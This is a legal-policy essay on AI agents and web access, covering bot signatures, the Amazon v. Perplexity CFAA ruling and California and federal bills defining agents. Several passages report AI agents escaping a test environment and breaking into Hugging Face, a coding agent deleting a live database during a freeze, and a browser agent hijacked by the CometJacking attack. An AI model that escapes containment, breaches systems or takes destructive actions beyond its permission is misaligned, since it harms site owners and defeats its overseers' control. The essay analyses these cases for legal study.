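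SerpApi and Perplexity had argued that SearchGuard can't "control access" to pages that any person may read. The court disagreed and compared SearchGuard to a front door with facial recognition that opens for residents but not for strangers. But facial recognition identifies residents, while SearchGuard can only estimate whether a visitor behaves like software. If higher courts accept the reasoning, that estimate will determine who may access copyrighted works behind such a system under federal law. The system could block a person's own AI assistant or a person with an unusual browser, although only someone who then got around it would risk liability.

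Together, these rulings give publishers good reason to block automated visits instead of relying on robots.txt requests. The login rule in the scraping cases created the same pressure, and some of the harm falls on readers.

### How a signed request works

Cloudflare's dispute with Perplexity was hard to settle from outside because a program can borrow any user-agent string, and many companies may share a cloud provider's internet addresses. Amazon's demand that Perplexity's shopping agent identify itself runs into the same difficulty. Web Bot Auth, a draft protocol at the IETF, would let a program prove which operator's key it holds. The version of September 2026, by Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, works like this:

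1. The operator generates a pair of linked keys. The private key makes signatures and stays secret. The public key can check a signature but can't make one.
2. The operator publishes the public key in a directory at an address it controls, such as a fixed page on its own website.
3. When its program requests a page, the program uses the private key to sign a few facts, including the name of the site it is visiting, the address of the directory and the time at which the signature expires. It sends the signature along with the request.
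4. The website fetches the public key from the directory, or uses a copy it has saved, and checks the signature.

If the signature is valid, somebody who holds a key from that directory signed the request. A third party could copy the request and resend it to the same site, so the draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours.

In August 2025, the programmer Simon Willison looked at what ChatGPT's agent sent to a website. Its user-agent string was that of a Chrome browser, and he briefly thought OpenAI was being dishonest, until he noticed a signature that pointed to chatgpt.com and was valid for one hour. The program Cloudflare caught had also posed as Chrome, but it sent no signature that would show the site whose it was.

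According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature doesn't reveal who operates the agent, and it isn't evidence that the agent is harmless or has permission to make the request. An operator with a bad reputation can abandon its address and set up another. The protocol also doesn't identify the human user or show that they gave the agent any permission.

Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes how this problem affects the company's own products. Its URL Scanner can be a "verified bot" because Cloudflare directs the scanner's traffic. Browser Rendering, which runs browsers for other people's programs, also signs its requests but can only be a "signed agent". The signature identifies the company whose computers sent the request, so a court deciding who was responsible for a purchase or a theft would still have to find out whose instructions the program was following.

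Unsigned requests prove even less. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* says that Google signs only some of Google-Agent's requests, and it tells site owners to keep checking IP addresses as well. The scrapers that publishers most want to stop have no reason to sign their requests. Akamai's *AI Pulse* estimates that evasive scrapers generate nearly three times as much traffic as AI bots.

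### What a law could take from a technical standard

A statute can safely rely on a standard as a way to exercise a right that the statute itself defines. Article 4 of the directive, for example, defines what the owner may reserve, and robots.txt is one way to reserve it. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily, goes further by committing them to use crawlers that follow RFC 9309. An owner who knows that can rely on the file without wondering what software could read in a given year.

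Making it an offense in itself to ignore robots.txt would be much riskier. The offense would depend on the undefined word "crawlers", and courts would have to decide whether a fetcher is one, which the engineers never did. Each site's file would also have the force of law, whoever wrote it and for whatever reason, which is close to Justice Barrett's concern about private parties' drafting. A site could use its file to shut out a price-comparison service or a journalist checking it for discrimination.

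Some of the standard's technical defaults make poor legal rules too. If a crawler requests robots.txt and the server returns a response that the file is unavailable, the crawler may visit everything. A firewall that refuses all of a crawler's requests can produce the same response, so an owner who blocked a crawler outright might be treated under the standard as having placed no restrictions on it.

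Signatures are a better basis for narrow rules. A legislature could forbid signing with someone else's key, or presume that a signed request came from the operator of the directory unless the operator shows that someone stole the key. Neither rule requires a definition of a bot, but a law requiring all automated software to sign would. That law would also mainly burden people who meant no harm, such as a student with a forty-line script, because evasive scrapers would ignore it.

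The format is also still changing. The request that Willison examined gave the directory's address as unlabeled text. The September 2026 draft instead requires a labeled entry and lets websites choose whether to accept the old form. A statute that had copied the 2025 format would have been out of date in about a year, and the newer draft expires in March 2027. It would be better for a statute to describe what the signature has to prove and let an agency recognize the standards that prove it, even though the agency may take a while to catch up.

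## Amazon v. Perplexity, 2025 to 2026

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, runs on the user's own computer and opens websites much as Chrome does. Its optional AI agent, the assistant, can shop for the user. Amazon did not want the assistant in its store. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit had to decide who accesses Amazon's computers when the assistant shops there. No federal appeals court had applied the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) to an AI agent before.

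### How the assistant shops

Suppose a user logs in to Amazon and asks the assistant to find her some toilet paper. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a chain with four links:

1. The browser on her computer requests a page from Amazon's servers and displays it.
2. The assistant looks at the page and sends information about it, along with her request, to Perplexity's servers. The information includes screenshots.
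3. Perplexity's servers send back an instruction, such as which button to click.
4. The assistant carries out the instruction in her browser, and the browser sends any new request to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers therefore choose the steps but never contact Amazon. Each company built its case on one half of that sentence.

The design also explains why the companies fought over the user-agent string, the line of text a browser sends to identify itself. Facebook could block Power Ventures, which worked inside its users' Facebook accounts, by refusing requests from Power's IP address. Comet's requests come from the same addresses as its users' ordinary shopping, so Amazon needed another way to spot them. The user-agent string was the obvious one, but Comet identified itself as Google Chrome. Amazon's engineers eventually had to analyze network traffic and browser data to build what they called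 a digital fingerprint of the assistant.

### Amazon's case

According to Amazon, the dispute began in November 2024 with "Buy with Pro", a feature through which Perplexity placed customers' orders using a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself. Writing as Amazon's lawyer in the letter *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Kaba (2025) objected that customers could have trouble returning goods bought through someone else's account. He wrote that Perplexity had agreed to stop, and to keep AI agents out of the store until the two companies settled terms.

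Amazon first noticed Comet's assistant in early August 2025 and complained to Perplexity's chief business officer, Dmitry Shevelenko. He replied that Comet was not "agentic", which Amazon alleges in its lawsuit was false, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. On August 19 Amazon put up a technical barrier, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it. Amazon contacted the chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, twice in September, sent Kaba's letter on October 31, and sued in November under the CFAA and its California counterpart.

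Amazon's best legal argument was that its case resembled Facebook v. Power Ventures, which Facebook won. Like Perplexity, Power Ventures had its users' consent and bypassed a block after the site's owner told it to stop. Kaba quoted the Ninth Circuit's line that "technological gamesmanship" is no excuse once the owner has revoked permission.

Amazon also had practical reasons for wanting to know when an AI agent was in a customer's account. Kaba cited reports of an attack called CometJacking, in which one click could let an attacker use the browser to steal the user's data. He also said that Perplexity's terms gave it broad rights to collect passwords and payment methods while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe.

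Amazon said less about the shopping itself. Kaba complained that the assistant might miss the best price and did not offer to add a product to an existing delivery. These are real drawbacks, but a customer who dislikes them can stop using the assistant.

Amazon wanted agents to identify themselves so that it could refuse them access. Identifying its agent would have taken Perplexity only one line of text, but it would have shut the agent out of the store.

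### Perplexity's case

Perplexity argued that none of its computers had accessed Amazon's. It compared its assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card number at checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has accessed the store's website. It said that any intent to reach the checkout page was the user's, because the assistant did only what she asked.

The comparison holds for autofill, but Safari doesn't send Apple a picture of each page and receive instructions on what to click. Amazon argued similarly that servers that direct the assistant through protected pages are not passive.

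Perplexity said that users' credentials stayed on their devices and never reached its servers (Insurance Journal, 2025). This is compatible with Kaba's complaint, because a company's terms can reserve rights that its product doesn't use. Perplexity also said that Amazon was more interested in showing people ads. Amazon earns money when shoppers browse, and shoppers who send an agent to buy an item don't see Amazon's recommendations.

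Amazon runs a similar agent, "Buy for Me," which buys goods on other retailers' sites for Amazon's users. Some brands have objected that Amazon included their products without permission. This weakens Amazon's complaint about fairness, but it does not affect whether Perplexity broke the law.

Civil liberties groups backed Perplexity in the appeal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation filed a brief with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the AI research group EleutherAI (*Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*, 2026). The ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute filed another. The News/Media Alliance (2026), a trade group for news publishers, supported Amazon.

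### The injunction of March 2026

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the Northern District of California sided with Amazon, though she thought the question was close. Her short order barred Perplexity from using the assistant in the password-protected parts of the store. She accepted that the assistant entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission", but under *Power Ventures* that permission was not enough once Amazon had objected.

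The order never took effect, according to Ballard Spahr (2026), because the courts suspended it while Perplexity appealed. At the argument in June, a judge on the appeals panel worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding it, since Congress had passed the CFAA decades before AI agents existed.

### A tool, not a person

On August 4 the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. Most earlier scraping disputes had been about authorization, and both sides had assumed that the defendant accessed a computer. Judge Smith began his opinion with access. He followed *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court's 2021 case about a police database, which defined "access" as entering a computer system or a part of one.

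Smith found that Perplexity had not entered Amazon's system itself, because its servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. He then considered whether it had entered through the assistant. He wrote that the assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person". The CFAA's "whoever" covers people and companies but not software, so the assistant could not be the one accessing anything.

Treating the assistant as a tool does not settle much by itself, because it might be Perplexity's tool for entering Amazon or the customer's. Smith decided it was the customer's. In the passages that Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* reproduces, he acknowledged that Perplexity may receive screenshots and send instructions, but held that these activities "by themselves" did not amount to gaining entry. He did not explain at length why a customer who asks for toilet paper gains entry while Perplexity, which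 chooses each click, does not.

Smith distinguished two earlier cases. He wrote that the *Power Ventures* court had assumed without discussion that Power accessed Facebook, and had spent most of its analysis on authorization. In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a trial judge had found that the 2021 version of BrandTotal's browser extension, UpVoice, read only data that Meta had already sent to the user's computer, so BrandTotal was not accessing Meta's servers. Smith conceded that Comet's assistant does more than collect data passively.

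The assistant fell somewhere between UpVoice and Power. It clicks buttons, which UpVoice did not, but it does so in the user's browser. Power seems to have contacted Facebook from its own computers, since Facebook's first defense was to block Power's IP address. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) reads the opinion as treating whose computer sends the request as the decisive difference.

Like Judge Berzon in *hiQ*, Smith relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubt about a criminal law in the defendant's favor. He reasoned that if Perplexity had broken into Amazon's computers, the customers who sent it there might be guilty of conspiracy or aiding and abetting. He thought it unlikely that Congress had meant to expose them to criminal liability.

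Smith's argument carries a risk for customers. Under Amazon's theory a customer was at worst an accomplice, but under Smith's she is the only person who accesses Amazon. As long as she may use her account, she does not violate the CFAA merely by breaking the site's terms. But suppose Amazon closed her account and told her in writing to stay out, and she sent the assistant back through a new account. Her position would then be much like that of 3Taps, which kept copying Craigslist's ads after Craigslist banned it. Techdirt concludes that the ruling shifts liability without removing it, and that customers are protected from Amazon mainly by the bad publicity a suit would bring.

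Amazon's claim under the California statute failed for the same reason, and this is the weakest part of the opinion. California's law also covers a person who causes a computer to be accessed, and it defines access to include "causing input to" a computer's functions. When Perplexity's servers send the assistant a command to click a button, the click makes Amazon's computers do something. Smith agreed that the state definition might be broader but said the focus was still on the person "accessing or causing the access", and that this was the user. The user did cause the access, but it's hard to see why Perplexity didn't cause it too.

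The panel also disagreed with Chesney about harm. Smith thought that a customer who got a worse shopping experience would blame the assistant she had chosen, and that Amazon had offered little evidence that Comet made its systems less secure. An injunction would "impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

Bristows, a British law firm, asks in *Agentic AI* whether the court would have taken the security risk more seriously if it had known that OpenAI's agents would soon hack Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It might have, but that incident shows what agents can do when a company tests them without a customer in charge. Reports of hijacked browsers, like those Kaba cited, are more relevant to Comet.

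### What the court left open

Smith wrote that the court was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". He ruled only on access under the CFAA and its California counterpart, based on the evidence then before the court. He did not decide whether Perplexity had authorization, whether Amazon had lost the required $5,000, or whether Perplexity might be liable in tort for what the assistant does. He added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

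He also left open whether Perplexity might, on different facts, control the assistant so closely that Perplexity itself gained entry. In response to the ruling, the law firm Wilson Sonsini advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the sites their agents visit. Telemarketers escaped the autodialer definition through similar design changes. An AI company can route its agent's requests through the customer's computer without changing anything Amazon objected to.

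### An agent on its provider's servers

Many agents do not run in the user's browser. Wu (2026) points out in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent works on its own virtual computer. When such an agent opens Amazon's site, the request comes from the provider's machine rather than the user's, so the fact that saved Perplexity is missing.

If a direct connection is enough for access, the dispute moves on to authorization, where *Power Ventures* still governs. Amazon could then end the provider's permission by sending a letter, whatever the provider's customers wanted. Whether the same order was lawful or a federal offense could depend on where the agent's software ran, which most customers would not know.

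Two examples suggest that the location of the connection can't be the whole test of who accessed a system. If an office worker rents a computer in a data center, logs in to it from home and shops on Amazon, nobody would say that the rental company accessed Amazon. If a thief takes over a stranger's laptop and uses it to get into a bank's records, he has surely accessed the bank's system, even though his own computer never connects to it.

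In both examples, the person who accesses the site decides where the computer goes and what it does there. Smith's reservation about "control" suggests the same, but with an AI agent, the customer chooses the store and the goal while the provider's model chooses the clicks. If choosing the clicks counted as control, Perplexity would have lost. So Smith must have meant something more by "control", perhaps choosing the site or using the visit for the provider's own ends.

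Wu would turn that last idea into a rule. A provider whose agent follows a user's instructions would be presumed to share the user's authorization, unless the website shows that a particular visit served the provider's own purposes. The presumption would apply wherever the software runs, so Comet and a server-based agent would be treated alike. Wu draws on agency law, which limits an agent's authority to the principal's business, and on Orin Kerr's argument that an account holder's rights extend to anyone acting for her. Power Ventures would probably still be found to lack authorization, because it used its members' Facebook accounts to advertise itself.

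The main practical difficulty is that the website never receives the user's instruction. Amazon can tell that an agent opened forty product pages but not whether the customer asked for a thorough comparison. Wu answers that Amazon can examine the requests that reach its servers and get the rest from the provider once a lawsuit begins. A single visit that serves both the customer and the provider is a harder case. An agent might buy the toilet paper and also save the prices it saw for the provider's own shopping service. Saving them isn't necessary for the purchase, so Wu's test seems to make the provider liable, even though Amazon's servers received exactly the requests that the purchase required.

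### An agent that no user directed

Smith could point to a customer who had made a request. Shortly before the ruling, two AI companies disclosed incidents that involved no customer. Techdirt reports that during a test, OpenAI's agents found an unknown software flaw, escaped from their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched its own records and found something similar. It had told its models that their whole environment was simulated, but because of a configuration error part of it was real.

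If an agent is only a tool, the CFAA's "whoever" most naturally refers to the company that ran the test. Techdirt compares the case to the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988 and disabled parts of it. A court convicted the worm's author, Robert Morris, and nobody thought the worm itself had committed the crime. But the CFAA requires intentional access. Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, even if he didn't mean to crash them, whereas OpenAI's testers gave their agents a goal and the agents worked out how to break in themselves.

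The tool theory can therefore leave nobody liable under the CFAA. A customer might ask Comet's assistant for the lowest price on paper towels, and the assistant might guess the password to a page of staff discounts. Under Smith's reasoning, the customer accessed the page but didn't intend to. Perplexity would argue that it never accessed anything, and both conclusions could be correct.

That result is tolerable for a criminal law, which shouldn't punish people for break-ins they didn't intend. It would be harder to defend if a provider kept selling agents that it knew were repeatedly guessing passwords, since a court might well infer intent. Civil claims such as negligence don't depend on the CFAA's idea of access, and in California a company can no longer defend itself by arguing that its AI acted autonomously.

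### When a supplier becomes the actor

McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed the ruling as a correction of Chesney's order. In comments on the same post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, raised a problem the ruling leaves unsolved, which is that courts still have no settled way to decide whether the supplier of a service or its customer performs a legally significant act.

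Goldman starts from two cases that seem to conflict. Cablevision, a cable company, ran a service that recorded television programs for its customers, and a court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. But Ticketmaster won its 2007 injunction against RMG, not against the brokers who used RMG's software. As Goldman has always understood it, RMG handed its customers the software and kept helping them, for instance by relaying their requests through its own IP addresses. He asks whether Smith's reasoning means that Ticketmaster should have pursued only the brokers, or whether RMG's defeat means that Amazon should beat Perplexity on some other legal theory.

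Goldman thinks the opinion invites courts to examine exactly how a provider helps its users. At some point the help becomes so extensive that the provider is the one acting. He calls this line "undefined and currently invisible" and expects it to lead to inconsistent rulings and expensive defenses.

The cases are easier to reconcile than he suggests, because they applied different laws. One of the laws that RMG probably broke, the DMCA, forbids supplying certain tools, so a company can violate it without visiting the site. The CFAA's access rule names only the person who accesses the computer. Someone who helps is liable only if the person they help commits an offense, and a customer shopping in her own account does not.

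Even so, the invisible line between access by Perplexity and access by its users matters under the CFAA, and Perplexity's history suggests where it might fall. With Buy with Pro, Perplexity logged in to accounts that it managed, so it plainly accessed Amazon, even though customers had chosen the goods. If Perplexity relayed Comet's requests through its own IP addresses, as Goldman believes RMG did, the ruling's central fact would no longer hold.

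The update that got Comet past Amazon's barrier is a harder example. Perplexity decided on it within a day, without any customer asking for it, and it seems closer to what RMG did than anything else in the record. But Perplexity doesn't enter Amazon's computers by shipping an update to its customers, so the CFAA fits poorly. The DMCA fits better, and Wilson Sonsini lists it among the claims that the ruling left untouched. Amazon would have to show that its barrier controlled access to copyrighted works, but it described the barrier as a protection for private customer accounts.

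### Amazon turns to its terms

On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, calling the assistant "uniquely reckless". The court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues in the trial court.

On September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Perplexity allegedly told the judges something that "its own servers contradicted". Amazon has not yet proved this. If the disputed statement concerns how Comet connects to the store, it could reopen the question of access, because Smith ruled only on the record he had.

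Constantin also describes Amazon as now relying on contract law instead of hacking law. A contract claim is straightforward against customers, who have agreed to Amazon's Conditions of Use. Amazon can close the account of anyone who uses a forbidden agent, but it loses a customer each time, and Wu found nothing in the record to suggest that it had closed any Comet user's account.

Perplexity is a more attractive target for Amazon than the customer is, but it is less clearly a party to the contract. Perplexity could argue that the customer is the one using Amazon, citing the Ninth Circuit and Judge Chen's narrow reading of "use" in the Bright Data case. Amazon might answer that Perplexity accepted the conditions when it opened its own accounts for Buy with Pro, or that it induced customers to break the conditions they had accepted.

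The day before it filed the new complaint, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta said at launch that Muse could use what people share with it without seeing their passwords. If Muse logs in from Meta's own servers, Amazon would have a stronger CFAA claim against Meta than it had against Perplexity.

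An Amazon spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. The comparison suits Comet less well than it suits an app that lists restaurants and sells their meals, because a Comet user already has an Amazon account and sends the assistant there herself.

Amazon told Muse's users in a popup that continued access by "an unauthorized AI agent" violated conditions that Amazon's customers had agreed to. A customer who reads the popup and carries on can no longer say she didn't know the rule, although Amazon withdrew permission only from her agent and left her own account open.

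## Bills that define AI agents, 2025 to 2026

When the Ninth Circuit decided *Amazon v. Perplexity* in August 2026, it had no statute that defined an AI agent, though two legislators had tried to write one. California state senator Christopher Cabaldon wanted a definition that many state laws could share, and he based it on what the software can do. U.S. senator Mark Warner of Virginia wanted to give people's agents a right to use large online platforms, and he defined them by whom they act for.

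### Three tests in California

Cabaldon introduced SB 1106 in February 2026. Its main practical effect would have been to make the state's Office of Emergency Services consider agentic AI when advising on AI threats to critical infrastructure, and it would not have restricted any company. Cabaldon mostly wanted the definition itself. He argued that without a way to tell kinds of AI apart, the legislature could regulate some tools too heavily and others too lightly.

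California already defined generative AI by the content a system produces, but an agent can also do damage through its actions. *SB 1106* (2026), an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, gives the example of a coding agent from Replit. In 2025, the agent reportedly deleted a live company database during a freeze on changes, wiping out data on more than 1,200 executives.

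The June 2026 version of the bill defined agentic AI as "stochastic artificial intelligence" that is capable of all of the following:

- pursuing "multistep or abstract objectives" by breaking them into tasks or delegating them;
- carrying out actions, such as running code, using outside tools, making purchases or logging in to accounts;
- "Egressing the network or shell" of the AI system or its user, which means getting out of it (a shell is a program that runs typed commands on a computer).

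Nobody opposed the bill, but the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit, made its support conditional on a different definition.

The Center's first target was the word "stochastic". A system is stochastic if chance affects its output, so that the same request can get different answers. Large language models usually are, because they pick each word partly at random from the likelier candidates. The Center objected that the word describes how today's models are built and would exempt other agents that are just as risky. An agency would also have to establish how stochastic a system was before it could enforce anything. The objection is even better than the Center made it, because the randomness is often a setting. A developer could make the model always choose the likeliest word, and then argue that its agent, which buys the same things as before, is no longer stochastic. (Small irregularities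 in how the hardware calculates may remain, which would give both sides' expert witnesses plenty to discuss.)

The Center also objected to the word "all". Suppose a hospital runs an agent to reschedule operations. The agent makes plans, changes records and logs in to staff accounts. Nothing it does leaves the hospital's closed network, so it arguably fails the last test, even though a mistake would hurt patients just as much as if the agent had passed.

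The June text also excluded any system that responds only to direct prompts and cannot access a network or shell. This exclusion had no effect, because a system without that access already failed the definition's last requirement.

### The July rewrite

On July 1 the Assembly committee agreed to replace the definition with one that Cabaldon had supplied. GovBuddy's *SB 1106* (2026) reproduces the amended bill. The new definition covers an AI system that "can pursue multistep or abstract goals" by dividing up or delegating the work on its own initiative. The system must also change course in response to results, "rather than waiting for user instruction or consent", and be able to act in the world. The new definition omits the word "stochastic". Purchases, logins and the use of outside tools are now only examples of acting in the world, so the hospital's agent would qualify.

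The phrase about consent makes it unclear whether the definition covers an agent that asks the user before every purchase. The answer depends on the word "can". If the user is able to switch the confirmations off, the agent can act without consent even if it never does, which raises the same issue as the old dispute about an autodialer's "capacity". The committee had also added agentic AI to a yearly inventory of high-risk automated systems in state agencies, and leaving out supervised agents makes little sense for that purpose. The state would surely want to know about an agent that holds an employee's password, even if the employee approves each step.

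The definition's list of examples breaks off at "or operating outside its own". The June text suggests the missing words are "network or shell", while "environment" would be wider. The committee's analysis has the same gap, and the amended bill repeats it in both places where the definition appears. The omission does little harm, because the phrase is only the last of several examples and a court could ignore it without changing much. In a law that punished people, though, it would help the defense. Cabaldon meant other laws to borrow the definition, so they could have copied the gap.

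The Center had proposed its own definition, which required any one of three abilities. But it also required "multiple coordinated AI agents", so it would exclude a single agent, even one that planned, made purchases and logged in.

The Center's wording matches a distinction that the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, reported in February 2026 after analyzing academic definitions. It described an AI agent as a system that perceives its environment and acts on it with some autonomy, using tools as needed. Agentic AI, by its account, generally means several such agents that divide up a complex job and work on it for a long time with little supervision. This distinction may fairly describe how researchers use the terms, but it would make a poor legal test because the number of agents in a system depends largely on how its developer describes it. One company might describe a shopping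 assistant as a single agent, while another might describe the same software as three agents that plan, read pages and click.

### Simple and broad

The committee thought the June definition was "neither simple nor broad". It said a shared definition should be simple because a company's duties can depend on it, and nobody should have to study a system's design to learn whether a law applies. It also said the definition should be broad because AI changes quickly, and a narrow one can miss a system that raises the same concerns but works differently. The committee recommended focusing on "what a system does, rather than how it does it". It suggested covering any AI system made of "one or more agents" that can break down tasks, adapt, and act toward complex objectives, "autonomously or semi-autonomously".

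The history of the autodialer supports this advice, since Congress defined autodialers by a number generator that callers later stopped using. But the committee's own wording isn't especially simple. It defines agentic AI using the terms "agents", which it leaves undefined, and "semi-autonomously", which nobody has a way to measure.

The committee also argued that later laws can easily narrow a broad definition, for instance by regulating only a "covered AI system", but that a narrow definition is hard to broaden. It noted that California's general definition of AI took effect in January 2025 and appeared in 13 sections of the state's codes eighteen months later. I hesitate to count this as evidence for a broad definition.

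The count shows how often drafters borrow a definition, and each time they have to remember to narrow it. A broad definition is harmless in a law under which agencies list their agents, but SB 1106 would have made the same definition available for a law banning agents.

The Senate had passed the bill 39 to 0, and the committee approved it 12 to 0. On August 5 the Assembly's appropriations committee put it on the suspense file, which holds bills that would cost the state money, and on August 13 the appropriations committee held it there. A definition costs nothing by itself, so the expense presumably came from the inventory or the risk analysis. The legislature finished its session on August 31, so the definition would have to return in a new bill.

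### A right of entry for agents

Warner published a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act on June 29, 2026, and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on July 21. The U.S. Senate sent it to its commerce committee. As the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes it, the introduced bill has the same main parts as the draft. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, it lapses and Warner would have to reintroduce it.

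Senator Warner's draft would let a user appoint a "custodial user agent" to shop, post or change account settings on a large platform "on the same terms as a user", and would require the platform to maintain an interface for the agent. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) traces the idea to a 1968 Federal Communications Commission ruling that made telephone monopolies let customers attach their own devices.

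Only large platforms would have to admit agents, and a platform counts as large if it had more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States in any month of the past year. A shop with 40 million customers in most months and 51 million in December would therefore have to admit agents for the following year. It is unclear whether people who use a free search engine without an account are its "customers". AI services count as platforms too, so a popular chatbot might have to admit its rivals' agents.

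Platforms could still charge reasonable fees or set limits for heavy use, in proportion to what the access costs them. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Mark Warner's office gives the example of an agent that checks a price thousands of times an hour. The courts' gate test for scraping did not measure volume. A platform could also refuse an agent that failed its security standards. It would have to report the refusal to the FTC and, in the draft, give the provider 14 days to fix the problem. The provider could then appeal to the FTC.

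In return, the provider would have to register with the FTC before its agents used the interface. The agents would have to be loyal to the user. They could not benefit themselves at her expense, use her data for advertising, or go against her directions or reasonable expectations. They would have to keep records of what they did for her and could not pass her authority to another company's AI system without her specific permission. No contract could waive these duties.

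### Ordinary scripts

Even a script that reorders detergent every month seems to qualify as a custodial user agent, because the definition requires only a "software-based agent" and doesn't use the draft's term for AI.

The bill's name, the AI AGENT Act, is weak support for the argument that an "agent" must have some discretion. The name is an acronym of the full title, and Judge Russell had already held in the BOTS Act case that an acronym cannot narrow a statute's text. *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, describes an AI agent as a system that acts "autonomously or according to preestablished rules", which also suggests that scripts are included.

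An advantage of including scripts is that a customer's right to use a program would not depend on whether it contains a language model, and nobody would have to measure autonomy. But people who write small programs would take on duties that Warner designed for companies.

### Agents that fail to qualify by behaving badly

The draft's definition of a custodial user agent requires the user to have authorized the agent to interact with the platform "in a transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". These are good qualities in an agent, but including them in the definition causes a problem, because the duties of loyalty and care apply only to custodial user agents. If an agent hides from the platform, keeps no records and ignores the user's attempts to dismiss it, its provider can argue that it was never a custodial user agent and that neither duty applied.

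The defect may be less serious than it looks. The four adjectives could describe only the user's permission, in which case an agent that later misbehaved would still be covered. A provider that had registered with the FTC could hardly deny that its product was the kind it had registered. An unregistered agent would have no right to the interface, and the FTC could still use its general power over deceptive business practices. Still, the bill could easily be repaired by defining the agent as software that a user has authorized to act for her on a platform, and moving transparency, documentation and the rest to the list of duties.

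Another weakness is that the draft places the duties on the agent, which is software and can't pay a fine. California's AB 410 had the same flaw with bots until its drafters moved the duties to the people who use them. Warner's draft does require the provider to take "reasonable measures" to make its agents comply, and it lets the FTC attribute "a pattern or practice of violations" to the provider. But if a provider has taken reasonable measures and its agent makes one disloyal purchase, it isn't clear that anybody has broken the law.

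Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, doubts that anyone could check an agent's loyalty. A log may show what an agent did, but there is no reliable record of why, and an honest mistake about what the user wanted can look much like favoritism. She also thinks the registration scheme may assume the FTC is more independent than it is, since the Supreme Court upheld the President's power to fire commissioners of independent agencies in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

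### Users who run their own agents

Because the draft counts a user who runs her own agent as a provider, the student with a forty-line script would have to register with the FTC before using the interface, and the FTC could take up to 180 days to evaluate her registration. As both provider and user, she would also have to make real-time records of her script's actions available to herself on request, and she could not waive her right to them.

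Warner's office says registration is meant to guard against malicious apps that pose as helpful ones. It mentions "This Is Your Digital Life", the quiz app through which the consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained Facebook users' data. This danger is a reason to register companies that offer apps to the public, but it has little to do with someone who wrote her own program.

With a complete exemption, however, a company could publish an agent, have each customer install it on her own computer, and claim that each customer was running it on her own behalf. The platform would see many identical programs but no provider. A narrower exemption could cover only people who run software that nobody else supplied to them for commercial gain, although a platform would have trouble checking that too. The draft lets the FTC accept registration by self-attestation, which could reduce the burden to filling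 in a form.

### The browser and the side door

Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't address an agent that controls the user's browser and deals with the platform as if it were the user. The bill is written for agents that connect through a separate channel, where the platform can check them. Perplexity's Comet assistant connects the same way the customer does.

The summary from Warner's office and the text of the U.S. Senate draft differ on whether such an assistant would have to register. According to the summary, only registered agents will be able to access large platforms on a user's behalf. The draft is narrower, requiring registration before an agent uses "an interface described in subsection (a)". Subsection (a) describes no interface, but subsection (b) does, so the drafters presumably meant (b). On that reading, an assistant that never uses the interface would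 not need to register.

After the Ninth Circuit's ruling, a provider might prefer to run its agent in the customer's browser, where it would avoid registration and, unless the facts were different, liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The platform could still try to block the agent. But Amazon had difficulty detecting Comet, which suggests that providers of the agents most worth registering would have the least reason to register them.

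The bill also does not cover agents that act without a user's authorization. When Warner introduced it, he cited the attack on Hugging Face. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, a later investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents carried out the attack and that more than 1,200 had used an unsanctioned message board. None of them was a custodial user agent, because no customer had authorized them. A separate bill in Warner's package, on testing advanced models before release, is much more relevant to such attacks.

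### Who is not a person

Another of Cabaldon's bills, SB 1159, excludes AI from the meaning of "person" in several California statutes but does not define an agent. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) lists the affected sections, which are in laws on public records, open meetings, rulemaking, administrative hearings, environmental review and coastal development. In these laws, the word "person" helps determine who can demand a document or take part in a proceeding.

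The bill passed both houses with no votes against it and reached Governor Gavin Newsom on August 28. He had until September 30 to sign or veto it. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) explains that a bill on his desk would become law if he did neither.

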